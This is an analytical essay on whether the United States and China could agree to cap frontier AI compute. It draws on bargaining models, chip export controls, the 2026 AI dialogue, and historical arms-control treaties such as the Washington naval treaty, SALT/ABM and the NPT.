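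A small gap is a problem in both models. Stafford and Trager's follower refuses to give up a good chance of winning, whereas Gan's follower may be willing to sign but could overtake the leader before anyone reacts. A very large gap makes Stafford and Trager's leader unwilling to share, but it gives Gan's leader more time. Gan's leader would need to be at least 11.6 months ahead for a pause to start if the follower had the same compute and learned nothing from the leader. If the follower had a quarter of the compute, 4.9 months would be enough.

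The models also differ on the follower's ability to resume racing. Stafford and Trager want to preserve it because it stops the leader from abandoning the bargain. In Gan's model, it is a danger to the leader, and inspectors are there to detect it. A deal that shared technology with China to keep it interested would therefore need better monitoring whenever the sharing improved China's own research.

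### How a country should be able to leave

Some shifts in alternatives come from outside the deal. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) designs exit terms for an agreement between China and the NATO countries to limit training compute. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse.

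A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice promptly would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

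Leaving out a withdrawal clause wouldn't make exit impossible. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw, under strict conditions, after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks the rise of an outside competitor might qualify. A government with no legal exit is more likely to cheat. Finke also expects governments to prefer agreements with a plausible way out, because their views on AI may change quickly.

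A notice period warns the other members of a departure without relying on inspectors to detect it. But a follower could announce its departure and start cheating the same day, while the leader kept to the limits for the full four months. At month 24 of Gan's pause, the follower would need 5.74 months to catch up, so the leader would still be ahead when the notice expired. By month 36, the follower would need less than four months. A notice period that is safe at the start of a five-year agreement could therefore be too long near the end.

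MIRI's 12-month exit would better protect the countries that stay, but it relies on a departing government to help neutralise its own chips when that government has the least interest in cooperating. Finke's fixed term is also weak because, if companies expect the limit to lapse, they can spend the last year preparing to train much larger models the day after it does.

### Chips that reduce a defector's head start

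In the shared example, under Nash's terms, either country would gain by breaking the cap if going first raised its chance of winning by more than about 16 percentage points, to 86% for the leader or 46% for the follower. An agreement that kept the advantage of going first below that level could survive without much trust.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose doing this with the chips themselves. Each AI chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had been doing or block forbidden work. The chip would not have to reveal everything else about the computation, so it could ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, much as the missile sensor did in 1987.

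Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In the first, the chips only verify what each country is doing, and a country that stops complying can immediately use its chips freely. In the second, the chips enforce rules that no country can change alone. If one country secretly found a way to disable those rules, they would still restrict its rivals' chips, and it could build a long lead while the others worked out how to unlock their own hardware. Under the first kind, the others could start racing as soon as they noticed the cheating.

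In a simple model of the choice to defect, Aarne and Petrie assume that winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. A country then gains by defecting first only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, the figure drops to 56%. They admit that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes cooperation look more stable than it probably is, since a government would presumably prefer defeat by a rival to extinction.

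Both governments would have to trust the hardware. One suggestion is for each side to build the protective casing for the other's chips, since it would want that casing to be hard to open. Another is to closely examine one in every thousand finished chips, chosen at random. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, this would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. A government could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and install them in a secret data centre. Those chips would be less useful if they needed a regularly renewed licence to operate.

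A verification-based agreement would collapse faster than one with built-in rules, because every country would have a large stock of unrestricted chips ready to use. Aarne and Petrie still think it would probably be more stable, since no country could get far ahead before the others responded. They would change their minds if a few hours of forbidden computing could win the race or cause a catastrophe, which they did not consider plausible in 2025. When countries have several months to respond, as in Gan's example, being able to respond quickly is worth more than having built-in rules that only one side might know how to bypass.

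## How good each state's alternative is in late 2026

In Gan's example the follower starts six months behind, which is close to the real gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that American models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because outsiders cannot compare models that companies keep in-house.

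The United States appears to have a much larger lead in computing power, about ten to one by Astral Codex Ten's estimate. If China stays within seven months of the United States with a tenth of the chips, it must be using them very well, learning a great deal from American companies, or both. How much it relies on each matters for bargaining, because if American companies slowed down, China could continue its own research but would have less to copy.

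### What the American advantage in compute is worth

Nobody knows how to convert a ratio of chips into a chance of winning a race. For a rough answer, take Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, and suppose that each country's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. With ten times the compute, the United States would do research about 3.2 times as fast as China and have a 76% chance of winning. The table puts this into the shared example, along with Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2030:

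| American compute relative to Chinese | Leader's chance of winning | Alternatives (leader, follower) | Nash's terms (leader, follower) | Leader accepts an equal cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (now) | 76% | 56, 14 | 68, 27 | No |
| 17 times (2030, strict controls, slow Chinese chip production) | 80% | 59, 11 | 72, 23 | No |
| 5 times (2030, strict controls and fast production, or permissive policy and slow production) | 69% | 50, 20 | 63, 32 | No |
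| 3 times (2030, permissive policy, fast production) | 63% | 46, 24 | 58, 37 | Yes |

The leader starts to accept an equal cap when its advantage falls below about 3.6 to one, and it falls that far in only one of Rhodium's four forecasts. In every row, the follower would reject a cap that froze a ten-to-one advantage. If the real race is similar, each of these two simplest caps is unacceptable to one side now and will probably stay that way until 2030, so negotiators would need something in between.

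This calculation leaves out algorithms, engineers and electricity. It also assumes that all of the advantage in chips turns into faster research, but the seven-month gap in models suggests that a lot of it doesn't.

American companies could also give up some of the lead themselves. Amodei wants them to slow down by no more than their lead allows, and a seven-month lead leaves little room to do so. Suppose slowing down reduces the leader's chance of winning from 70% to 65% and the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. The leader's alternative hardly changes, falling from 51 to about 50, while the follower's rises from 19 to about 25. Slowing down voluntarily would therefore leave Washington only slightly worse off if talks failed, but it would strengthen Beijing's bargaining position.

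China has the advantage in electricity. Spare power is of limited use without chips, but it makes each additional chip more valuable to China than to a country that would have to build a power station first. Electricity also affects how negotiators should measure a cap. If Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, a limit on a data centre's power would restrict China more than a limit on the computing it performs.

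### How many chips China can make

Estimates of Chinese chip production differ widely. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* (July 2025) reports that the US government expected Huawei to be able to make 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, while others projected 700,000 or more. Nvidia had already shipped more than 3.6 million of its newest chips by then, about 18 times Huawei's projected full-year output on the lower estimate and about 5 times on the higher one.

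Much of the disagreement is over whether to count chips whose main processing components were made by TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei secretly obtained these components through two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, and the higher estimate includes the chips built with them. The lower estimate is probably the better guide to what China could make alone, since TSMC will presumably be harder to fool again. But both estimates are more than a year old, and Chinese factories have had time to expand since then.

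Chip counts also overstate Huawei's production. In the forecast that Perry World House cites, Huawei's expected output was less than 1% of its American competitors' when measured in computing capacity. If China has a tenth as much compute as the United States, most of it must have come from abroad. China's alternative to a deal would then depend heavily on which foreign chips it can buy, rent or smuggle.

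### Licensed chips that China hardly buys

Since 2022, Washington has followed two incompatible policies on selling AI chips to China. The Biden administration set a performance cap and tightened it over time, a policy Rhodium calls "freeze-in-place". The Trump administration has leaned towards a sliding scale, letting Nvidia sell better chips as Chinese companies learn to make better ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, so that Huawei would have fewer customers at home.

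Under a sliding scale, Washington allows China to buy better American chips as Huawei's chips improve. Each Huawei advance therefore improves China's negotiating alternative in two ways, by giving it better domestic chips and access to better American ones. Rhodium points out that this gives Beijing another reason to support its own chipmakers.

The policy has also changed suddenly. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier American rules. The H20 is poor at training large models but good at running them. In July the administration said it would license the chip. Lutnick suggested that this was in return for rare-earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade.

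The best chip China can now buy under licence is the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent called the H200 a second-tier chip and said there had been "a paucity of orders" for it because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

The shortage of orders is surprising, given how often China has complained about export controls. In 2025 Rhodium expected Nvidia to have no trouble finding Chinese buyers for the much weaker H20, at least in the near term. The Chinese government may be holding the orders back. It already had ways to do so, including data-security rules it can apply to foreign hardware and a 2024 energy-efficiency rule that technically bars the H20 from new data centres.

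If Beijing is doing this, it is accepting weaker AI now in exchange for independence later. That suggests Beijing expects the race to last many years, or doesn't trust Washington to keep selling. In either case, offering more H200s won't persuade China to accept much restraint. An American negotiator trying to trade chips for a compute cap would have to offer better chips, or the machines for making them, which Washington guards most closely.

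Bessent's "many years" deserves some scepticism, since he was defending the administration's chip policy when he said it. It also isn't clear which stage of chipmaking he meant. By contrast, Asia Times reported in July 2026 a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would only speed up China's self-sufficiency.

### Rented chips and copied models

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting time on them in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia. Washington tried to stop this with its November rules. Four days after the Commerce Department announced them, Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed", but he can't have known that soon how well the rules would work.

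Two bills in Congress would go further than the department's rules or make them harder to undo. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the law on chip exports to cover renting chips through the cloud. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to check that each chip is still where its buyer said it would be, using either tracking technology or regular on-site audits. Rhodium reports that the second bill gained support from both parties because of large-scale smuggling.

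Passing these laws would worsen China's alternative but also make it harder for Washington to offer relief. A president can withdraw a department's rule as part of a deal with Xi, but only Congress can repeal a law, and Beijing would have good reason to doubt that Congress would cooperate. The bills would be more useful in bargaining if they let the president suspend them for a country that had accepted inspections.

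The copying of AI models is harder to stop than chip smuggling. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. The accusation comes from a rival government, but Anthropic has made a similar one about distillation. Such copying would help explain why China trails the US by much less in models than in chips.

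Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download, so China can win users abroad without owning the data centres that serve them. Downloadable models also limit what a pause could achieve, because inspectors can stop a company from training new models but can't recall the ones people have already downloaded.

### What China could gain without winning

Beijing may be less interested in reaching superintelligence first than it is in the shared example. Rhodium describes a strategy of spreading AI through nearly every industry, with special support for robots and smart factories, where China is already strong. This strategy requires many chips to run models but not necessarily the world's best model. That need explains why Rhodium thought selling China the H20 would matter even though the chip was poorly suited to training.

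Suppose these uses are worth 10 to the follower and a cap would rule them out. The follower's alternative then rises from 19 to 29, the surplus shrinks from 25 to 15, and the leader's share under Nash's solution falls from 63.5 to 58.5. A cap that allowed these uses would not change these numbers. China should therefore find a limit on training runs much easier to accept than a limit on its total stock of chips. The MIRI draft is close to a limit on training runs alone, since it sets no maximum on how many chips a country may run.

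The main trends pull the two alternatives in different directions:

| Development | United States without a deal | China without a deal | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on renting and smuggling chips | Better | Worse | Grows if they raise China's costs and a deal would lift them |
| More and better Chinese chips | Worse | Better | Shrinks if they also make racing cheaper |
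| Distillation of American models | Worse | Better | Changes little |
| American companies slow down for safety | About the same | Better | Shrinks |
| AI products become more profitable | Better | Better | Shrinks if a cap would rule them out |
| Serious AI accidents | Worse | Worse | Grows |

Most of the argument in Washington is about the first three rows. They strongly affect the terms each country could get, but they have much less effect on whether a deal is possible at all, which depends more on profits and accidents.

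### Countries that supply chips and countries that buy access

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan make money from the AI race whoever wins it. A compute cap would cost their chip, memory and equipment companies sales. If that loss came to 10 in the shared example and the two big powers had to compensate for it, the surplus from a deal would shrink from 25 to 15. A deal would still be worthwhile for the two powers, but they would need to include the compensation in its terms.

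These countries' freedom to profit depends on Washington. In 2025, ASML and the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron were still servicing machines that SMIC needed for advanced chips, and the Trump administration was considering whether to make the Dutch and Japanese governments stop them. It was also considering withdrawing the exemptions that let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix bring restricted American equipment into their own factories in China. The United States can therefore do economic harm to allies that refuse a cap. But ASML has no substitute, so a Dutch government that refused to enforce a cap could seriously weaken it. Taiwan would lose sales under a cap, but it also has reason to fear a race, because a crisis over the island is one way a race could turn into a war.

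Most countries other than the US and China can only buy or borrow access to AI. Even Europe, which is wealthy, has little computing power of its own. These countries' alternative to joining a deal between the US and China would be weak, because they couldn't get enough chips to compete.

For now, though, competition between the United States and China gives these countries some choice. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States has its own agreements, including one with the United Arab Emirates that was supposed to include terms shutting Chinese suppliers out of the country's data centres. Their governments can ask each side for better terms. They would lose that choice once Washington and Beijing signed a cap together, so they should ask for their share of the benefits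 before then.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

According to Fudan University, the two governments' leaders agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Accounts conflict on what the summit achieved on AI. A news aggregator reported a signed safety pact, while another source reported that there was no AI agreement. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson says that the leaders had constructive exchanges and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but mentions no pact. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed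 it in conversation.

Observers disagreed about how much the promise was worth. Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic setting and found the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the US-China dialogue on AI first met in September, during trade talks in the United States. In trade talks, negotiators can offer tariff cuts or chip licences in return for restraint on AI, and such side payments could make an unequal cap acceptable. But trade negotiators also have many other issues to settle, and may well give up progress on AI to settle them.

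Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results. The seventh item sets up an AI dialogue about risks and benefits, schedules the next exchange for November, and creates a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's wording, which is almost the same. One difference is the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese version sticks to "AI". Berkowitz also notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each government would have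 to tell the other.

Chinese commentators expected November's session to fill in some of these details. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a country that fails to report one, the account said, and finally bring more countries into the discussion. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that September's talks had been too rushed for specifics.

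American plans were similar. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, in addition to the incident channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing is the item on either agenda closest to the matched safety research that lengthens a pause in Gan's model, but it includes no inspectors to check that both sides are doing it.

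Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations, which is much narrower. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi says that AI must always remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

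It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Neither the Chinese account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's account of the trip describes a session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two sides should discuss next, still had a caption that placed the next session in November. Officials may have met without publicity or counted the talks around the summit as the session.

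None of these agreements limits compute. The Chinese lists of results from May, September and November include no cap on chips or training, and neither does the AI passage in the White House's September statement. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as involving no commitment to slow AI development.

### Why the agreements are so modest

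One explanation is that easier steps have to come first. Two governments can't sensibly cap dangerous AI before they agree on what makes it dangerous, and officials who have never exchanged a routine warning are unlikely to start by inspecting each other's data centres. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, takes a similar view of the September results in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), interpreting the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

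The record gives this explanation only modest support. The two governments agreed to a dialogue in 2023, held a round in 2024, and agreed to a dialogue again in 2026. Easy steps are a promising sign when each is a little harder than the last. The second attempt has added an incident channel and a principle about military AI, which is only a little progress for three years.

The other explanation is that neither government thinks its alternative to a deal is bad enough to justify concessions. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. He also insisted that the military agreement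 had "nothing to do with competition". He meant this as reassurance, but it also fairly describes everything the two sides have agreed so far, because each step is worth taking even if both countries intend to race as fast as they can.

The 2026 decisions that carried a risk or required a sacrifice all favoured racing. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met, at some risk to the summit and the trade truce. Beijing, if it is holding back orders for the H200, is giving up computing power that its companies could use today. Such decisions are usually better evidence of a government's priorities than agreements that require no sacrifice, so the second explanation looks stronger for now.

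Both governments could prefer a deal to a permanent race and still not want one yet. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, and Chinese commentators think American controls are speeding up those chipmakers' progress. Suppose the leader expects its chance of winning to rise to 0.8, and the follower expects its own to rise to 0.45. They then value racing at 59 and 31, so a cap worth 95 to them together leaves a surplus of only 5. Each also expects better terms if it waits. This combines Fearon's holding out with mutual optimism, and it would produce the regular meetings, friendly language and lack of limits seen in 2026.

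Even so, the talks are weaker evidence of each side's reservation value than they seem. A buyer has to be offered a car at $7,000 before turning it down reveals anything about what it is worth to them, and neither government's published results show that anyone proposed a particular cap. Bessent's remark that "we can't pause" was about a pause that China wouldn't observe, and China's complaints about Amodei were about a plan to keep China behind. Nobody has publicly asked either government to respond to a verified cap between parity and the present ratio, where the shared example suggests a deal could lie.

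The incident channel could make each government's alternative more or less attractive. If early warnings cut the risk of catastrophe in a race from 20% to 17%, the surplus from a cap would fall from 25 to 22. But the channel would also give each government a record of failures in both countries' laboratories. Officials who now regard loss of control as speculative might find a dozen reported escapes much more convincing than a survey of researchers. If they raised their estimates of the danger, both alternatives would look worse.

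Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the tariff cuts and the trade truce will probably take up most of their attention. Another statement about human control would fit either explanation. An agreement to exchange figures on each country's large data centres, or to give notice of the biggest training runs, would be much more informative, because both sides would give up some secrecy and a government that only wanted to race would gain little from it. A compute cap would also need such an agreement.

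## What past arms limits show about alternatives

Older arms talks provide more useful evidence than the talks of 2026, which can't settle the arguments about leads, threats and how long a limit would last. In the older talks, governments had to answer specific offers to limit battleships, atomic bombs and missile defences, and the archives show what some of them privately thought of the terms.

### The Baruch Plan

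In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed putting atomic energy worldwide under an international authority, with automatic punishment for violations. The United States would have destroyed its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other country could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first. It abstained when the commission voted in December, and because it had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further.

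Moscow's best alternative to an agreement was to build its own bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Stalin had launched a crash programme to do so in August 1945. Stalin's cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, show the two men carefully editing Soviet proposals and even adding international inspections. But according to the article, they probably did not think a deal was possible or desirable. They also wanted to stop Washington from gaining politically from its nuclear monopoly. Andrei Gromyko, who represented Moscow on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

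American officials disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected a lead of three or four years at most. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that many others expected a much longer one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and called the industrial contest an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The disagreement resembled the mutual optimism in bargaining models, except that one side, Bush and Conant, was right.

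The terms made acceptance even less attractive to Moscow. The plan called for an early survey of Soviet resources, and the United States could have backed out afterward and kept the results. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that Moscow held only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and would have to show both first. War on the Rocks points out that a freeze at any stage of the early arms race would have preserved American superiority.

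Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it had more than enough reasons to fail, including Stalin's hostility to foreign inspectors and weak support in Washington, where many officials saw the bomb as a source of diplomatic power. The United States was also demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, so giving up the bomb would have left it weaker there.

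The American nuclear monopoly after World War II was the widest lead possible, yet it didn't persuade the Soviet Union to accept limits. It made the United States less willing to compromise, while the Soviet Union compared the offer with the position it expected to reach in a few years. If Chinese leaders expect to make their own advanced chips by the early 2030s, a ten-to-one American advantage in compute today may be just as unlikely to persuade them.

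### Battleships and the lowest ratio Japan would accept

The United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships when their delegates met in Washington in November 1921. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the conference by proposing to scrap a large number of ships, including many still under construction. He wanted Japan to keep six tons of battleships for every ten that the United States and Britain each kept. Japan wanted seven. Naval officers on both sides thought the difference could decide a war. Under the resulting treaty's limit of 525,000 tons for the United States, it came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

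Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau read the Japanese government's secret telegrams to its delegation and learned that Japan would settle for a ratio of ten to six. Hughes held out for that ratio, and Japan accepted it. The Americans had learned Japan's reservation value, the least it would accept. If the leader in the shared example knew that the follower would accept 19, and the leader could credibly make a final offer, it could demand up to 76 instead of the 63.5 that Nash's solution predicts.

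The codebreaking may not have decided the outcome. NSA's *United States Cryptologic History* notes that Britain and the United States both demanded the lower ratio and that the *New York Times* had guessed Japan would accept it. Japan was the weakest of the three naval powers and would have fallen much further behind without a treaty. Hughes learned from Japan's decoded instructions what its government would settle for, but those terms were still much better than Japan could expect from a building race.

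The American alternative was also worse than it looked. The United States had the industry to outbuild Japan, but its politicians were unwilling to spend the money. After the treaty, it didn't even build all the ships it was allowed. Britain and Japan did, and they also built many cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. According to the NSA history, the real balance between Britain, the United States and Japan in the following years was almost 5-4-3. At that ratio, Japan had about 75% of American strength, more than the 70% that Hughes had refused it.

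Still, being ahead helped the United States in 1921, but not in 1946. Japan had little hope of catching up with American shipyards, whereas Stalin expected to have a bomb soon. The comparison suggests that a lead in the capacity to build weapons is more useful in bargaining than a lead in existing weapons. For AI, the American lead in chipmaking would then help US negotiators more than a seven-month lead in models.

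Agreeing on a ratio didn't always lead to a treaty. At Geneva in 1927, Britain offered to extend the Washington ratio to cruisers, but at a total tonnage that no American government would pay for. Japan wanted a higher ratio, and the talks collapsed. The United States and China could likewise agree on how to divide compute between them but not on the total.

### Safeguard as a bargaining chip

In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of up to 12 sites for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. The Senate split 50-50 on it that August, and the vice president's vote saved it. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union began in November.

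The diplomat Roland Timerbaev recalls, in an account from the PIR Center (2024), a Russian think tank, that Washington at first mainly wanted to limit missile defences, in which Moscow was making progress, while Moscow wanted to limit offensive missiles, in which Washington was far ahead. By December 1970 the two sides had swapped priorities. Garrity and Mahan explain in *Nixon and Arms Control* that the Soviet Union was rapidly adding missiles and proposed a treaty on defences alone. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger insisted on limiting both, and counted on Safeguard, the US missile defence system, for leverage.

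In February 1971 the Soviet leadership agreed in principle to combine a treaty on missile defences with a freeze on some offensive weapons, although it still preferred a treaty on defences alone. This is the best evidence that Safeguard, the American missile defence system, worked as a bargaining chip, because Moscow wanted limits on American defences badly enough to accept a combination it had tried to avoid.

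But Moscow had other reasons to compromise. It wanted an agreement on Berlin, and Nixon and Kissinger thought their opening to China gave them more room to press the Soviets. Soviet planners also had little enthusiasm for an expensive contest in missile defence. The CIA noticed in 1970 that they had scaled back Moscow's defences, probably because a determined attack could overwhelm the system.

*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) uses declassified records to show how confused the American strategy became. In April 1970, Washington offered to limit each side to defending its capital. Nixon and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them get money for more missile defense sites. Soviet negotiators showed interest instead, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that Congress would find out and stop funding Safeguard, the American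 missile defense program. A year later, the Americans proposed four sites for themselves and one for the Soviet Union, which the Soviet side considered absurd.

The American missile defence system was weak. In January 1971 White House staff cited an estimate that four sites would save only about ten more American missiles from a Soviet attack than having no defence. Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for defending the missile fields, but he kept asking for those sites, partly to put pressure on Moscow. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), American briefing notes, concedes that the full system could never have passed Congress.

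Perhaps the threat worked because Nixon wasn't simply bluffing. In *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, Spinardi (2010) finds no definitive proof of Nixon's intentions in the archives, but thinks Nixon also wanted to protect Americans against a small Chinese attack. Moscow had reason to fear that a few sites would grow into a national defence.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each side two defensive sites, which they cut to one in 1974. A separate five-year agreement froze offensive missiles at levels that gave the Soviet Union more launchers, with 1,607 land-based missiles to America's 1,054 and 740 submarine-based missiles to America's 656. In 1975, the House of Representatives voted to shut down the only completed site of Safeguard, the American missile defense system, days after it became fully operational. Safeguard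 probably helped Nixon get the freeze on offensive missiles, but it had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

The United States kept MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and can send each to a different target, out of the SALT I agreement. It was ahead in MIRVs, and Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, cites an official American estimate that this lead gave it about 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700 under the agreement. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year. Kieninger considers the decision not to ban MIRVs a serious mistake.

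Nixon could trade away most of Safeguard because Congress didn't want it, but he valued MIRVs too much to trade them. As with trade restrictions, the most believable threats are the hardest to give up in a deal. If American officials expand data centres now to get a better deal later, their successors may prefer to keep the data centres.

### Restraint in return for reactors and protection

Almost every country eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, even though it seems to preserve the kind of lead that countries without nuclear weapons should reject. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons, and all other members had to promise never to acquire any. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament and share civilian nuclear technology. TheCollector's *How the Cold War Superpowers Tried to Reduce the Threat* notes that the treaty took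 no country's weapons away and that many countries did not sign at first.

Most of the non-nuclear states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had little to gain from refusing. Many could not have built a bomb, and West Germany and Japan, which could have, already had American protection. The promise of civilian nuclear technology mattered too. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, when it was trying to buy a Canadian reactor. Members also gained from their neighbours' restraint, since a country might accept permanent nuclear inferiority to the United States if it no longer had to fear its neighbours building a bomb.

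India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. They had more dangerous neighbours or weaker protection than most countries that joined. India had lost a war to China in 1962, watched China test a bomb two years later, and failed to get a security guarantee it considered adequate from the nuclear powers. Pakistan wouldn't join without India. Israel was surrounded by hostile states and had no formal alliance.

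Sharing civilian nuclear technology could also help countries build weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Stafford and Trager's deal has the same weakness if technology shared with a follower would help it resume the race. The security guarantees would be even harder to copy, because the United States could protect South Korea from other countries' nuclear weapons but can hardly offer to protect China from American AI. The treaty is therefore a better model for bringing in third countries than for a deal between the two leading powers.

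Finke suggests that fear helped governments accept the treaty's intrusive inspections, and cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. This gives some support to the view that shared danger makes limits possible. But the treaty required inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons, so the five nuclear powers could keep inspectors out of their weapons programmes however much they feared war.

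### What ended the agreements

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. Many of its naval officers had never accepted the ten-to-six ratio, and Yardley's 1931 book about the codebreaking, which sold well in Japan, made things worse. By then the armed forces were gaining power in Tokyo, and naval leaders who wanted parity expected to do better without limits. They were wrong about their alternative, because in 1940 Congress, which had been reluctant to pay for ships in the 1920s, voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70%.

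The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. It let either side leave on six months' notice if its supreme interests were in jeopardy, and President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001. Burr, writing a month earlier, says the administration was worried about missiles from Iraq and North Korea and regarded the treaty as a Cold War relic. Moscow and Washington were reportedly close to a compromise that would have allowed more American tests, but the White House still wanted to scrap the treaty eventually.

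The United States' alternative, leaving the treaty, had improved for reasons that had little to do with the treaty itself. Spinardi argues that missile defence came to seem more effective mainly because the expected attack had become much smaller, rather than because the technology had improved. Defences that could not have stopped thousands of Soviet warheads might stop a few North Korean ones. Leaving had also become less risky because Russia was much less able than the Soviet Union to respond with a build-up.

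North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union had offered to supply it with power reactors. The Soviet Union collapsed without delivering them, and North Korea lost its main protector. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. According to Finke, the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

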